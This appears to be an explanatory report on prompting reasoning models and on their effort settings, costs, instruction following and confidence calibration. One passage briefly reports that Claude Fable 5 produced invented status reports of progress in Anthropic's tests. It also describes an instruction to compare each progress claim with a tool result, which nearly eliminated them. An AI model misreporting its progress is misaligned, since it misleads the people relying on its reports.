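The guides differ most on whether to ask a model to check its work. Anthropic generally advises developers to ask Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and says this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. But *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete such requests, because Opus 5 checks its work without being told. Asking makes it repeat the checks, which uses more tokens without improving quality. For long jobs, *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers to request explicit checks. The table compares this advice with OpenAI's.

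| Model | Developer's advice on checking |
|---|---|
| Most current Claude models | Ask for a check against stated criteria |
| Claude Opus 5 | Delete requests to check, including requests to have a subagent do it |
| Claude Fable 5, on long jobs | Set a method and an interval for checks, and give them to separate subagents |
| GPT-5.5 | Name the tests or other checks to run after a change |
| GPT-6 Astra | Limit testing on small changes |

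Separate checkers tend to do better than self-criticism on Fable 5, presumably because they don't start from the assumptions of the model that did the work. Anthropic also recommends telling Fable 5 to compare every claim of progress with a tool result before reporting it. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide gives no counts, however, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

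### Why old instructions overshoot

Many older prompts contain a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Developers wrote such lines because earlier models often failed to use a tool when they needed it, and a few unnecessary calls were acceptable. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same line can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead.

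Suppose 300 of 1,000 messages to a help desk need a search of the company's policy. An older model given a plain instruction searches for 180 of those 300. Changing the instruction to "ALWAYS search" raises that to 270 but also causes 100 unnecessary searches for the other messages. A newer model might search for 290 of the 300 when given the plain instruction. If it takes "ALWAYS" literally, it searches for all 1,000 messages, and 700 of those searches are unnecessary.

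For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises reserving words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, such as a safety rule or a required field. For judgement calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends stating the condition that should decide them.

A model that follows instructions more closely can also seem less capable. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* gives the example of a code review prompt that limits the report to serious problems. Sonnet 5 may find the same bugs as an earlier model but leave out those it judges too minor. It then reports a smaller share of the known bugs, and a team comparing the two models could conclude that Sonnet 5 is worse at finding them. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding with a confidence and severity rating, then filtering the list.

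Contradictory rules also cause trouble. When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the instruction files and the user's message conflicted. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder, and customers pay for thinking. Anthropic replaced the system prompt's rule to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

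Whether a prompt should ask for brevity depends on the model. GPT-5.6 writes more briefly than GPT-5.5 by default. OpenAI warns that a request for brevity kept from an older prompt can make its answers too short, and recommends specifying what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence and any important caveat. Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models. Lowering its effort doesn't reliably shorten them, but a brief instruction to be concise does.

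### Step-by-step requests and refusals

Asking a model to reason step by step becomes useful again when its built-in reasoning is turned off, because it can then work through a problem only in its visible answer. In that case, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to think the problem through before answering and to mark the final answer with tags so that a program can extract it.

Other instructions may also have to be put back when thinking is off. Claude Sonnet 5 is then less likely to use tools or consider a search, and needs an explicit reminder. Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its reply as ordinary text, so the tool never runs. It can also leak internal tags into the reply, and telling it not to think makes this more common. Anthropic says that for most tasks, Opus 5 does better with thinking on at low effort than with thinking off at a similar cost.

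Encouraging a model to think carefully can still help when its reasoning is limited. If Sonnet 5 has to run at low effort for speed, Anthropic suggests telling it that the task involves several steps of reasoning and that it should think carefully. *Steering thinking* warns that the effect of such phrases can depend on their exact wording, and recommends changing the effort level first.

Asking a model to think carefully is different from asking it to write out its thinking, which several Claude models may refuse to do. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5. On these models, a prompt that tries to get the internal reasoning into the reply can lead to a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". An application can be set up to send refused requests to another model. Users may then get a weaker model, because Anthropic warns that on Fable 5 these prompts cause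 more requests to end up with the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says that returning summaries instead of the raw reasoning prevents misuse. It probably means distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's output. An Anthropic support page mentions distillation-related abuse in connection with its checks on stored reasoning. The rule also catches innocent prompts, including some that follow Anthropic's own earlier advice. Its 2025 tips included a sample mathematics prompt that asked Claude to "show your complete reasoning".

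Anthropic suggests asking instead for a brief explanation of the answer or an outline of what the model did. A tutoring application, for example, could replace "write out all your thinking" with "give a solution with every step that a student needs in order to check it". The new prompt asks for an explanation written for the student, which is what a tutor wants. Developers can switch off thinking in Opus 5, but it is also on the list of models that may refuse to write out their reasoning, and Anthropic recommends relying on thinking for those models. Developers can also switch off thinking in Claude Haiku 5.5, which isn't on the list, so the old technique suits it better.

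### What the developers agree on

The guides agree on the list at the start of this section. In its advice on GPT-5.6's "pro" mode, OpenAI names the goal, relevant context, constraints, required evidence, success criteria and output format, and adds that asking the model to "think harder" is unnecessary. Anthropic recommends the same things in different places in its guides, but puts more weight on giving reasons for instructions. According to Anthropic, "Never use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them, because Claude can generalise from the explanation and might also avoid other symbols the program can't read. Anthropic also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will confuse Claude too.

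Google's guide for Gemini 3, from late 2025, recommends concise, direct prompts and warns that the model may over-analyse elaborate prompting techniques designed for older models. Google and Anthropic both advise putting long documents first and the question after them. However, Google's general prompting guide from the same period recommended always including a few examples, a much stronger position than OpenAI's.

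In its notes on running R1, published with the open-weight model in January 2025, DeepSeek advised against using a system prompt. For mathematics, it suggested asking the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The box was probably the more useful part of that request, because a program can then locate the answer. DeepSeek dropped the restriction on system prompts when it updated R1 four months later. Google's guide and DeepSeek's notes should not decide how anyone prompts a model from late 2026, but they show that OpenAI and Anthropic are not the only developers whose advice differs.

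### A prompt rewritten

The following invented prompt is for a shop's returns assistant, which can look up orders and search the returns policy. It is typical of prompts for chat models.

> You are a world-class customer service expert with 20 years of experience. Today is 3 December 2026.
>
> CRITICAL: You MUST ALWAYS search the returns policy before answering.
>
> Think step by step and write out all your reasoning first. Then look up the order. Then search the policy. Then list every rule that might apply. Then decide. Then double-check your decision.
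>
> Example: "I've changed my mind about this lamp." Answer: "No problem! You can return it within 30 days."
>
> Example: "This kettle doesn't suit my kitchen." Answer: "No problem! You can return it within 30 days."
>
> Be friendly and empathetic. Be concise.
>
> NEVER promise a refund. Staff must approve every refund.
>
> Reply in JSON with the fields "decision" and "message".
>
> REMEMBER: ALWAYS search the returns policy first. NEVER promise a refund.

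A version for a current reasoning model might look like this:

> Answer customers' questions about returning items to our shop. Customers usually read the reply on a phone.
>
> Base each decision on the order record and the returns policy. Search the policy when the answer depends on a rule you have not read in this conversation. If a missing fact would change the decision, ask only for that fact.
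>
> The task is complete when the decision follows from the order record and a specific rule, and the customer knows what to do next.
>
> Staff must approve every refund, so never promise one unless the order record shows their approval.
>
> Choose one decision: accept, refuse or refer. For example, refer a kettle that stopped working 40 days after delivery. The 30-day limit has passed, but the item is faulty, and staff decide such cases.
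>
> Start the message with the decision, then give the rule and the next step. Leave out general reassurance and background.

The new prompt is slightly longer than the old one, but most of it is about the shop, whereas most of the old one was procedure and repetition. Rewriting a real system prompt of several thousand words this way would probably make it shorter.

| Deleted text | Reason |
|---|---|
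| World-class expert | It says nothing about the job. Anthropic does recommend giving Claude a role, so a plain one such as "returns assistant for a homeware shop" could stay. |
| Today's date | According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 already knows the date in UTC. On a model that doesn't, the date has to stay, because the 30-day limit depends on it. |
| "MUST ALWAYS search" | It would trigger a search even when a customer only says thank you. |
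| The fixed sequence of steps | The order of the steps doesn't matter here, and many questions don't need all of them. |
| "Write out all your reasoning" | Several Claude models may decline, and the customer doesn't need it. |
| "Double-check your decision" | Opus 5 checks anyway. For other models, the new prompt gives a standard to check against. |
| The two examples | Both teach the same answer, which the policy already contains, and might lead the model to give it for a faulty item too. |
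| The JSON instruction | OpenAI recommends its Structured Outputs setting, which makes the reply fit a given format. |
| The closing reminder | It repeats two earlier rules. |

The additions supply information that the model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as the shop's practice of referring late claims for faulty goods to its staff. The new example covers that case and gives the problem, the method and the answer, as Anthropic suggests. The sentence about phones explains why messages should be short. "Be friendly and empathetic" became a description of the message itself, because OpenAI considers such broad labels ambiguous. If the shop finds the replies too cold, it can add a sentence on how to respond to a customer who reports a fault.

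The rule on refunds keeps the word "never" because it has no exceptions, but it shouldn't be the only protection. The shop can give the assistant a tool that requests refunds but none that pays them, so a mistake in the text can't cost the shop money.

The rewrite is a reasoned but untested guess, so the shop would have to compare both versions on its own past messages. It also assumes that reasoning is on. If the shop ran the prompt on GPT-6.1 Terra with effort set to "none", the model would have to give its decision before working anything out, because "decision" is the first field in the JSON. Adding a field before it for the relevant dates and the rule would let the model work through those first. Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking off would need a further check, since Anthropic warns that it can skip a necessary tool call when the application also requests JSON. The assistant might then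 decide on a return without looking up the order.

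## How much should the model think, and what does more thinking cost?

A deployer should usually start at the model's default effort level and then test one level lower. Extra thinking helps most on long jobs with many dependent steps, such as programming, and least on simple requests and questions about facts the model never learned. The highest settings often cost much more for a small gain. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse or make a model less likely to follow formatting instructions. Most of the evidence for both problems comes from 2025 models, and some of it comes from tasks researchers built to expose these problems.

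### Which tasks gain from more thinking?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on professional work, programming, science and general knowledge into a single score. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did at each effort level. OpenAI released this model in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra since then.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole test | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
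|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

The step from low to medium added nine points and used 77% more tokens. Going from medium all the way to max added only five points and tripled the tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used 11 times as many output tokens at max as at low, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. (The two models' scores come from different versions of the index, so they don't show which model is better.)

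An average over such different tasks hides large differences between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at max, a much steeper rise than in the table above.

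In a second version, the testing software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Astra then scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at max. The huge gap between effort levels in the first version, where Astra kept losing its earlier reasoning, had almost disappeared. A developer whose application discards earlier reasoning should probably fix that before paying for a higher effort level.

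In the standard test, Astra oddly scored 35.2% at "none", twice its score at "low". Astra doesn't accept the "none" setting, so it isn't clear what that run measured.

Higher effort also improves results on long office projects. AA-Briefcase is an Artificial Analysis test of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 was rated 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at max. The ratings work like those in chess, where a 250-point gap means the stronger player should score about 81% of the available points.

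Extra thinking does much less for questions that depend on knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve answers to such questions and sometimes made them worse. A model that never learned a minor painter's year of birth can't deduce it, so a search tool would help more than a higher effort level.

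Simple deduction may not need a reasoning model. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C". Most models, including chat models, stayed close to perfect even on chains of 128 rules. The researchers then added a statement that contradicted a middle step and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The chat models scored practically zero. The reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

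That comparison is between different models, not between effort levels of one model. The prompt also never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when the rules conflicted, so some may have interpreted the task differently. Still, contradictory information is common in real work. A customer may say that a parcel arrived on Monday when the order record says Thursday, and an assistant that reasons first seems more likely to notice the conflict.

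Some work needs no reasoning phase. OpenAI lists voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification as common uses of the "none" setting, on models that accept it. For GPT-5.5, it recommends trying "low" first and moving to "none" only if the delay is still too long. "Low" is meant for tasks like drafting, data analysis and customer support, and "medium" for most programming and research. OpenAI advises using "xhigh" only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

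Anthropic gives similar advice for its top model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the model gets most of its capability gain by the high setting, which is the default, and the gains above that are uneven. Anthropic reserves the max setting for measuring the model's best performance and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter.

### What do the extra tokens cost?

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests, each visible answer is 500 tokens long, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The table compares two amounts of hidden reasoning at $40 per million output tokens, the price of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

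| | 300 reasoning tokens | 6,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request | 800 | 6,500 |
| Output tokens for 10,000 requests | 8 million | 65 million |
| Output cost for 10,000 requests | $320 | $2,600 |
| Wait before the answer starts | 6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Time to write the visible answer | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

The customer receives 500 tokens of text in both cases but pays eight times as much in the second. A 1,000-token prompt would add the same $80 to each bill at $8 per million input tokens. The waits are realistic, since Astra took between 3 and 200 seconds to start its answer in the tests above.

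Whether the extra $2,280 is worth paying depends on how many mistakes it prevents and what a mistake costs. Call the gain in accuracy $\Delta p$, the cost of one wrong answer $L$ and the extra cost per request $\Delta c$. More thinking pays for itself when

$$\Delta p \times L > \Delta c$$

Here $\Delta c$ is 22.8 cents. If the longer reasoning raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, the service gets 300 more right answers, at $7.60 each. That price is worth paying if a mistake means shipping the wrong spare part to a customer abroad, but not if the model only sorts emails into folders and a person can move a misplaced one in two seconds.

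Few services would need 6,000 reasoning tokens for every request. If a tenth of the requests need that many and the rest need 300, the average is 870, and the bill comes to $548. Adaptive thinking is supposed to make this split automatically. A developer can check this by comparing the reasoning tokens reported for easy and hard requests.

Agents take longer because they go through many rounds of reasoning and tool calls. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 25.7 minutes per task for Claude Opus 5 at high effort and 36.2 minutes at max. The Decoder gives the cost per task as $10.41 at high and $17.79 at max. Opus 5 also took more turns at max, an average of 103 compared with 76 at high, so some of the extra time and money went on additional turns as well as longer thinking before each step. The extra ten minutes matter much more to someone waiting to review each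 result than to someone who leaves the job running overnight.

On a long task, an agent can cost less to run when it thinks more. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra's run cost $26,098 at the max setting and $38,166 at the low setting, although the max run scored more than three times as high. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but a model that plans better presumably wastes fewer moves, and every move uses tokens.

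When comparing models, the cost of a finished task is also a better guide than the price per token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rated Astra and Fable 5.1 level at max effort, but Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 about 78,000. Both cost $50 per million output tokens at the time. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a task cost only about 60% more because Astra used fewer tokens.

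### Can a model think too much?

Inverse scaling means that results get worse as a model gets more of something that normally helps, in this case reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) found no inverse scaling on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. They therefore built five tasks to find conditions under which longer reasoning does harm.

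One type of task was a simple counting question with irrelevant details. For example, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, gives a probability that each is a particular variety, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but a model that reasons for long enough may try to use the probability. Other tasks involved predicting a number from several pieces of information, only some of them useful, and solving logic puzzles with many constraints. The researchers counted a trend only if accuracy changed by more than 2% (or the prediction error by more than a set amount) and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Several models of the time got worse on some of these tasks as they reasoned longer.

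The study shows that longer reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks to elicit those errors. The irrelevant details in the tasks are realistic, though, since customers' emails, legal files and search results often contain numbers that have nothing to do with the question.

Mistakes can also build up. The study of knowledge-intensive tasks cites 2026 research in which accuracy first rose and then fell as the chain of thought got longer, partly because errors accumulated. If every step is right with probability 0.999 and one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of a right answer after $n$ steps is

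$$0.999^{n}$$

which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Real models do much better than this on long problems, because they check their work and can recover from a wrong step. But the formula does explain why a problem that needs 100 steps is not helped by 900 more, unless those steps catch mistakes.

How a model was trained also affects whether it overthinks. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, accuracy collapsed when the model reasoned for longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the results erratic. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. This is a niche case with very short reasoning, but it suggests that developers can train away much of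 the problem.

Newer models seem to overthink less. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) described Opus 4.7 as less prone to overthinking than before, but warned that max effort still made it more likely. The average scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 don't fall as effort rises. Scores on some tasks could still fall without lowering the average, however, so a deployer can't assume that a higher setting is harmless. Longer reasoning may also change how much confidence a model expresses, whether or not the answer improves.

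### Do long reasoners forget their instructions?

A model can solve a problem correctly and still ignore a request to answer in Chinese or avoid commas. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that measures how well models follow such requests. Each of its 420 prompts is a mathematics problem with one, two or three constraints attached, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. A program checks whether the response meets the constraints, separately from whether the answer is right.

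The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in a prompt only 50.71% of the time. Larger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 met all of them 41.43% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen3-4B at 44.05%. Adding constraints to the prompts also reduced accuracy in mathematics, from 72.62% to 70.00% for Qwen3-32B and from 71.19% to 54.05% for the large R1 version.

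Fu and colleagues then sorted the responses of three models by the length of their reasoning, and those with the longest reasoning followed instructions least often. On its own, this doesn't show that length was the cause. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning, and models also broke more constraints on hard problems. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, so some of the longest may have been cut off before the model could comply.

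Two further experiments took a small version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and deliberately changed the length of its output. In one, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints its answers met. In the other, they trained copies of the model with different limits on response length. The copy with a limit of about 1,000 tokens met all constraints 19.05% of the time and averaged 28.73% on mathematics tests. The copy with a limit of about 8,000 tokens met all constraints only 14.29% of the time but averaged 39.82% on the mathematics tests.

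One possible explanation is that thousands of tokens of reasoning separate the instruction from the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints 59.29% of the time, up from 43.81%, but its share of right answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The researchers call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for that model but not for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Its share of right answers fell from 51.90% to 30.00%, and it met barely more constraints than before.

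Users of commercial models can't copy this remedy exactly, because they can't write into the hidden reasoning. If they repeat a rule at the end of the prompt, the reasoning still comes between the rule and the answer. A safer option is to have a program check the finished answer for measurable requirements, such as length or valid JSON, and send any answer that fails back to the model along with the rule it broke. The model has already done the mathematics by then, so the correction is less likely to disturb it.

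In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on more ordinary requests. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple rules such as a minimum word count, and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several dependent rules. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of IFEval rules that 13 of 14 models followed. Llama 3 8B dropped the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

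Those are mostly chat models prompted to reason. The effect was much smaller for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model it is based on. On ComplexBench, both differences were under one point. Differences this small could easily be chance, and R1 also went through other training that V3 didn't.

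Li and colleagues examined cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped models produce structured output, such as valid JSON, and meet unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and broke a word limit, or added a helpful explanation when the user had asked for only a quotation. The researchers also measured models' attention to the words of each rule while the models wrote the answer, and found that it was lower after reasoning.

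Asking the model to review its draft against the instructions helped it follow simple rules, bringing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5% back up to 87.6%, slightly above its score without reasoning. On ComplexBench, the same review often made results worse. It was more dependable to train a separate small program to predict whether a request would benefit from reasoning. Current models with adaptive thinking make a similar decision themselves, although their developers haven't said they designed adaptive thinking for this purpose.

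ReasonIF, a benchmark that Yongchan Kwon and colleagues published in October 2025, tests whether a model follows instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. The open models they tested complied in fewer than a quarter of their reasoning traces. This matters to researchers and anyone who wants to read the traces, but someone who sees only the final answer would hardly notice.

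Much of this may not apply to late-2026 models. Anthropic reports almost the opposite for its own models, saying that Opus 4.7 reasons more after each user message and that this helps it follow instructions over long sessions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it recommends high effort when an application needs strict instruction following, and warns that at low effort the model is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim.

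The two sets of findings may both be right, because they concern different kinds of instruction. "Search the policy before deciding" is part of the work, and a model that thinks too little may skip it. "Use no commas" applies only to the final text, and a model may overlook it while working on a hard problem. The large losses in the 2025 studies came from small open models and from chat models with a step-by-step prompt, so they are a poor guide to how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra will perform, but they are still a good reason to check format and content separately at each effort level.

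### What doesn't effort control?

On some models, effort barely changes the length of the visible answer. Anthropic says in its general description that effort affects all output, including the reply and tool calls. But according to its notes on individual models, which take precedence, effort has little effect on the length of Fable 5.2's replies, much as with Opus 5. Someone who lowers the effort to get shorter answers may get answers that are just as long but less carefully considered. OpenAI has a separate setting for answer length, called verbosity, with low, medium and high levels.

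The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic states that the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as those on Sonnet 5. For programming, it recommended starting at xhigh on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and at high on Opus 5, and the default on Opus 5.5 is medium. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often did better than earlier models at xhigh. A team that copies its old setting to a new model may therefore pay for thinking it no longer needs.

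Published scores can mislead when they were measured at a different effort setting from the one a customer uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0 at xhigh effort, but its default is high. The same table lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, measured at medium effort. Both figures are correct, but the 49.1% doesn't describe how Fable 5.2 performs at its default setting.

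Changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation can make the next request more expensive. Providers store the processed beginning of a long conversation in a cache and charge much less to reuse it. On Fable 5.1, cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price. According to Anthropic's guidance from the Opus 4.8 period, changing the effort makes the cache unusable, so the user pays to process the whole conversation again. Several newer Claude models accept an effort level for a single message and keep the cache, but only on some platforms.

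### How to choose the model, the prompt and the effort together

The choices of model, effort level and prompt affect one another. A small model that thinks hard may cost more than a larger one that thinks briefly, which is why Anthropic recommends comparing Haiku 5.5 at its two highest effort levels with Sonnet 5.5. A prompt that works at high effort may lack a reminder that the model needs at low effort. Finding the best combination for a job requires testing on that job.

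The returns assistant from the previous section can serve as an example. The shop could proceed like this:

1. Collect about 400 past messages for which staff have already settled the right decision. Include awkward ones, such as a late claim for faulty goods, a customer whose dates contradict the order record, and a message that only says thank you. Put half of them aside.
2. Decide what counts as a pass before looking at any answers. The decision has to match the staff's, the reply has to be valid JSON, the message has to start with the decision, and it mustn't promise a refund that nobody has approved. Record each of these separately.
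3. Run the current setup first, then the same setup one effort level lower, as OpenAI suggests for a move to GPT-5.6. Then try other models and the alternative prompt.
4. Run the most promising combinations at least five times on every message. Compare average accuracy, the share of messages that come out right every time, the worst mistakes, the cost per completed reply and the delay. For the delay, look at the slowest 5% of replies as well as the average.
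5. Test the winner once on the messages put aside. The best of many combinations usually owes part of its lead to luck, and this shows how much of the lead is real.

Testing every combination of model, effort level and prompt gets expensive. Three models, three effort levels and two prompts make 18 combinations, and running each five times on 200 messages takes 18,000 requests. At the prices in the example above, the output would cost between $576 and $4,680. Running all 18 once, then only the best three another five times, takes 6,600 requests, just over a third as many.

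Detecting a small difference between two effort settings takes more messages than most people expect. If, out of 200 messages, medium effort gets 14 right that low effort gets wrong, and low gets 6 right that medium gets wrong, medium is ahead by four percentage points. But if the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still happen about 12% of the time. The shop could reasonably choose low effort for now and collect more messages, especially if low effort's mistakes are harmless. A single unauthorised promise of a refund, however, may matter more than the four-point difference.

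The failures also show what to change. If the model lacked a fact, the prompt or the tools need to supply it. For other failures, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a more capable model if the current one had all the information, clearly tried and still got it wrong. It recommends more effort if the model skipped a file, didn't run the tests or stopped halfway. If the shop's assistant never opened the order record, it needs more effort. If it read both the record and the policy but still misapplied the 30-day limit, the shop needs a more capable model.

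Recording which model answered is also useful. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, safety checks redirected some requests to older Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output. A returns assistant would probably trigger such checks far less often, but someone testing a medical or security application could measure a mixture of models without knowing it.

The shop should keep the messages and run the test again whenever the model changes. If it moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting an effort level, the effort also drops, from the old default of high to the new default of medium. Running Opus 5.5 at both levels would show whether a fall in accuracy comes from the new model or the lower effort.

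## When a reasoning model states its confidence, how often is it right?

Reasoning models are right less often than their stated confidence suggests, and the gap is widest on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, none newer than 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Reasoning models usually judge their own accuracy better than comparable chat models do, but they are still overconfident on hard questions. Extra thinking makes their stated confidence more accurate when it also improves the answers, and can make it less accurate when it doesn't. One likely cause of this overconfidence is that the usual training reward penalizes a confident wrong guess no more than a hesitant one. A different reward has removed much of the overconfidence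 in small research models.

### How to score stated confidence

The basic check is to collect the answers a model gave at the same confidence and count how many are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

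$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 70%, of which 28 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 80%, so the stated figure is 15 points too high. Accuracy in the second group is exactly 70%. The ECE is therefore

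$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$$

Researchers subtract a model's overall accuracy from its average confidence to see whether it is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show. In the example, the difference is 85% minus 76%, or nine percentage points of overconfidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the confidence $q_i$ of each answer and its outcome $c_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages the squared differences:

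$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sum for the example is 48 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 + 28 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49 = 19.35, and dividing by 100 gives a score of about 0.19. Lower is better for both measures. The 12 confident mistakes account for more than half of this score.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help identify which answers are wrong. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has a higher stated confidence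 than every wrong one. The table compares the model above with two other invented models that are also right on 76 of 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 76% on every answer | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every right answer, 50% on every wrong one | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The second model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The third model is badly calibrated, although a user who had noticed the pattern could catch every mistake by checking the answers it gave with 50% confidence. Their Brier scores are almost the same, so no single measure is enough to judge a model's stated confidence.

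This also happens with real models. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before it started thinking. On mathematics problems it had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. It was right about 83% of the time and apparently stated a confidence near 83% for every problem.

Calibration measurements from small tests are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about six points on average, just by chance. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 from a hundred answers is therefore no evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

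### Reasoning models against chat models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets from difficult multiple-choice tests. Each model picked one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model beat its chat counterpart on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows two of the pairs on the factual questions.

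| Model | Type | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B | Chat | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | Reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |

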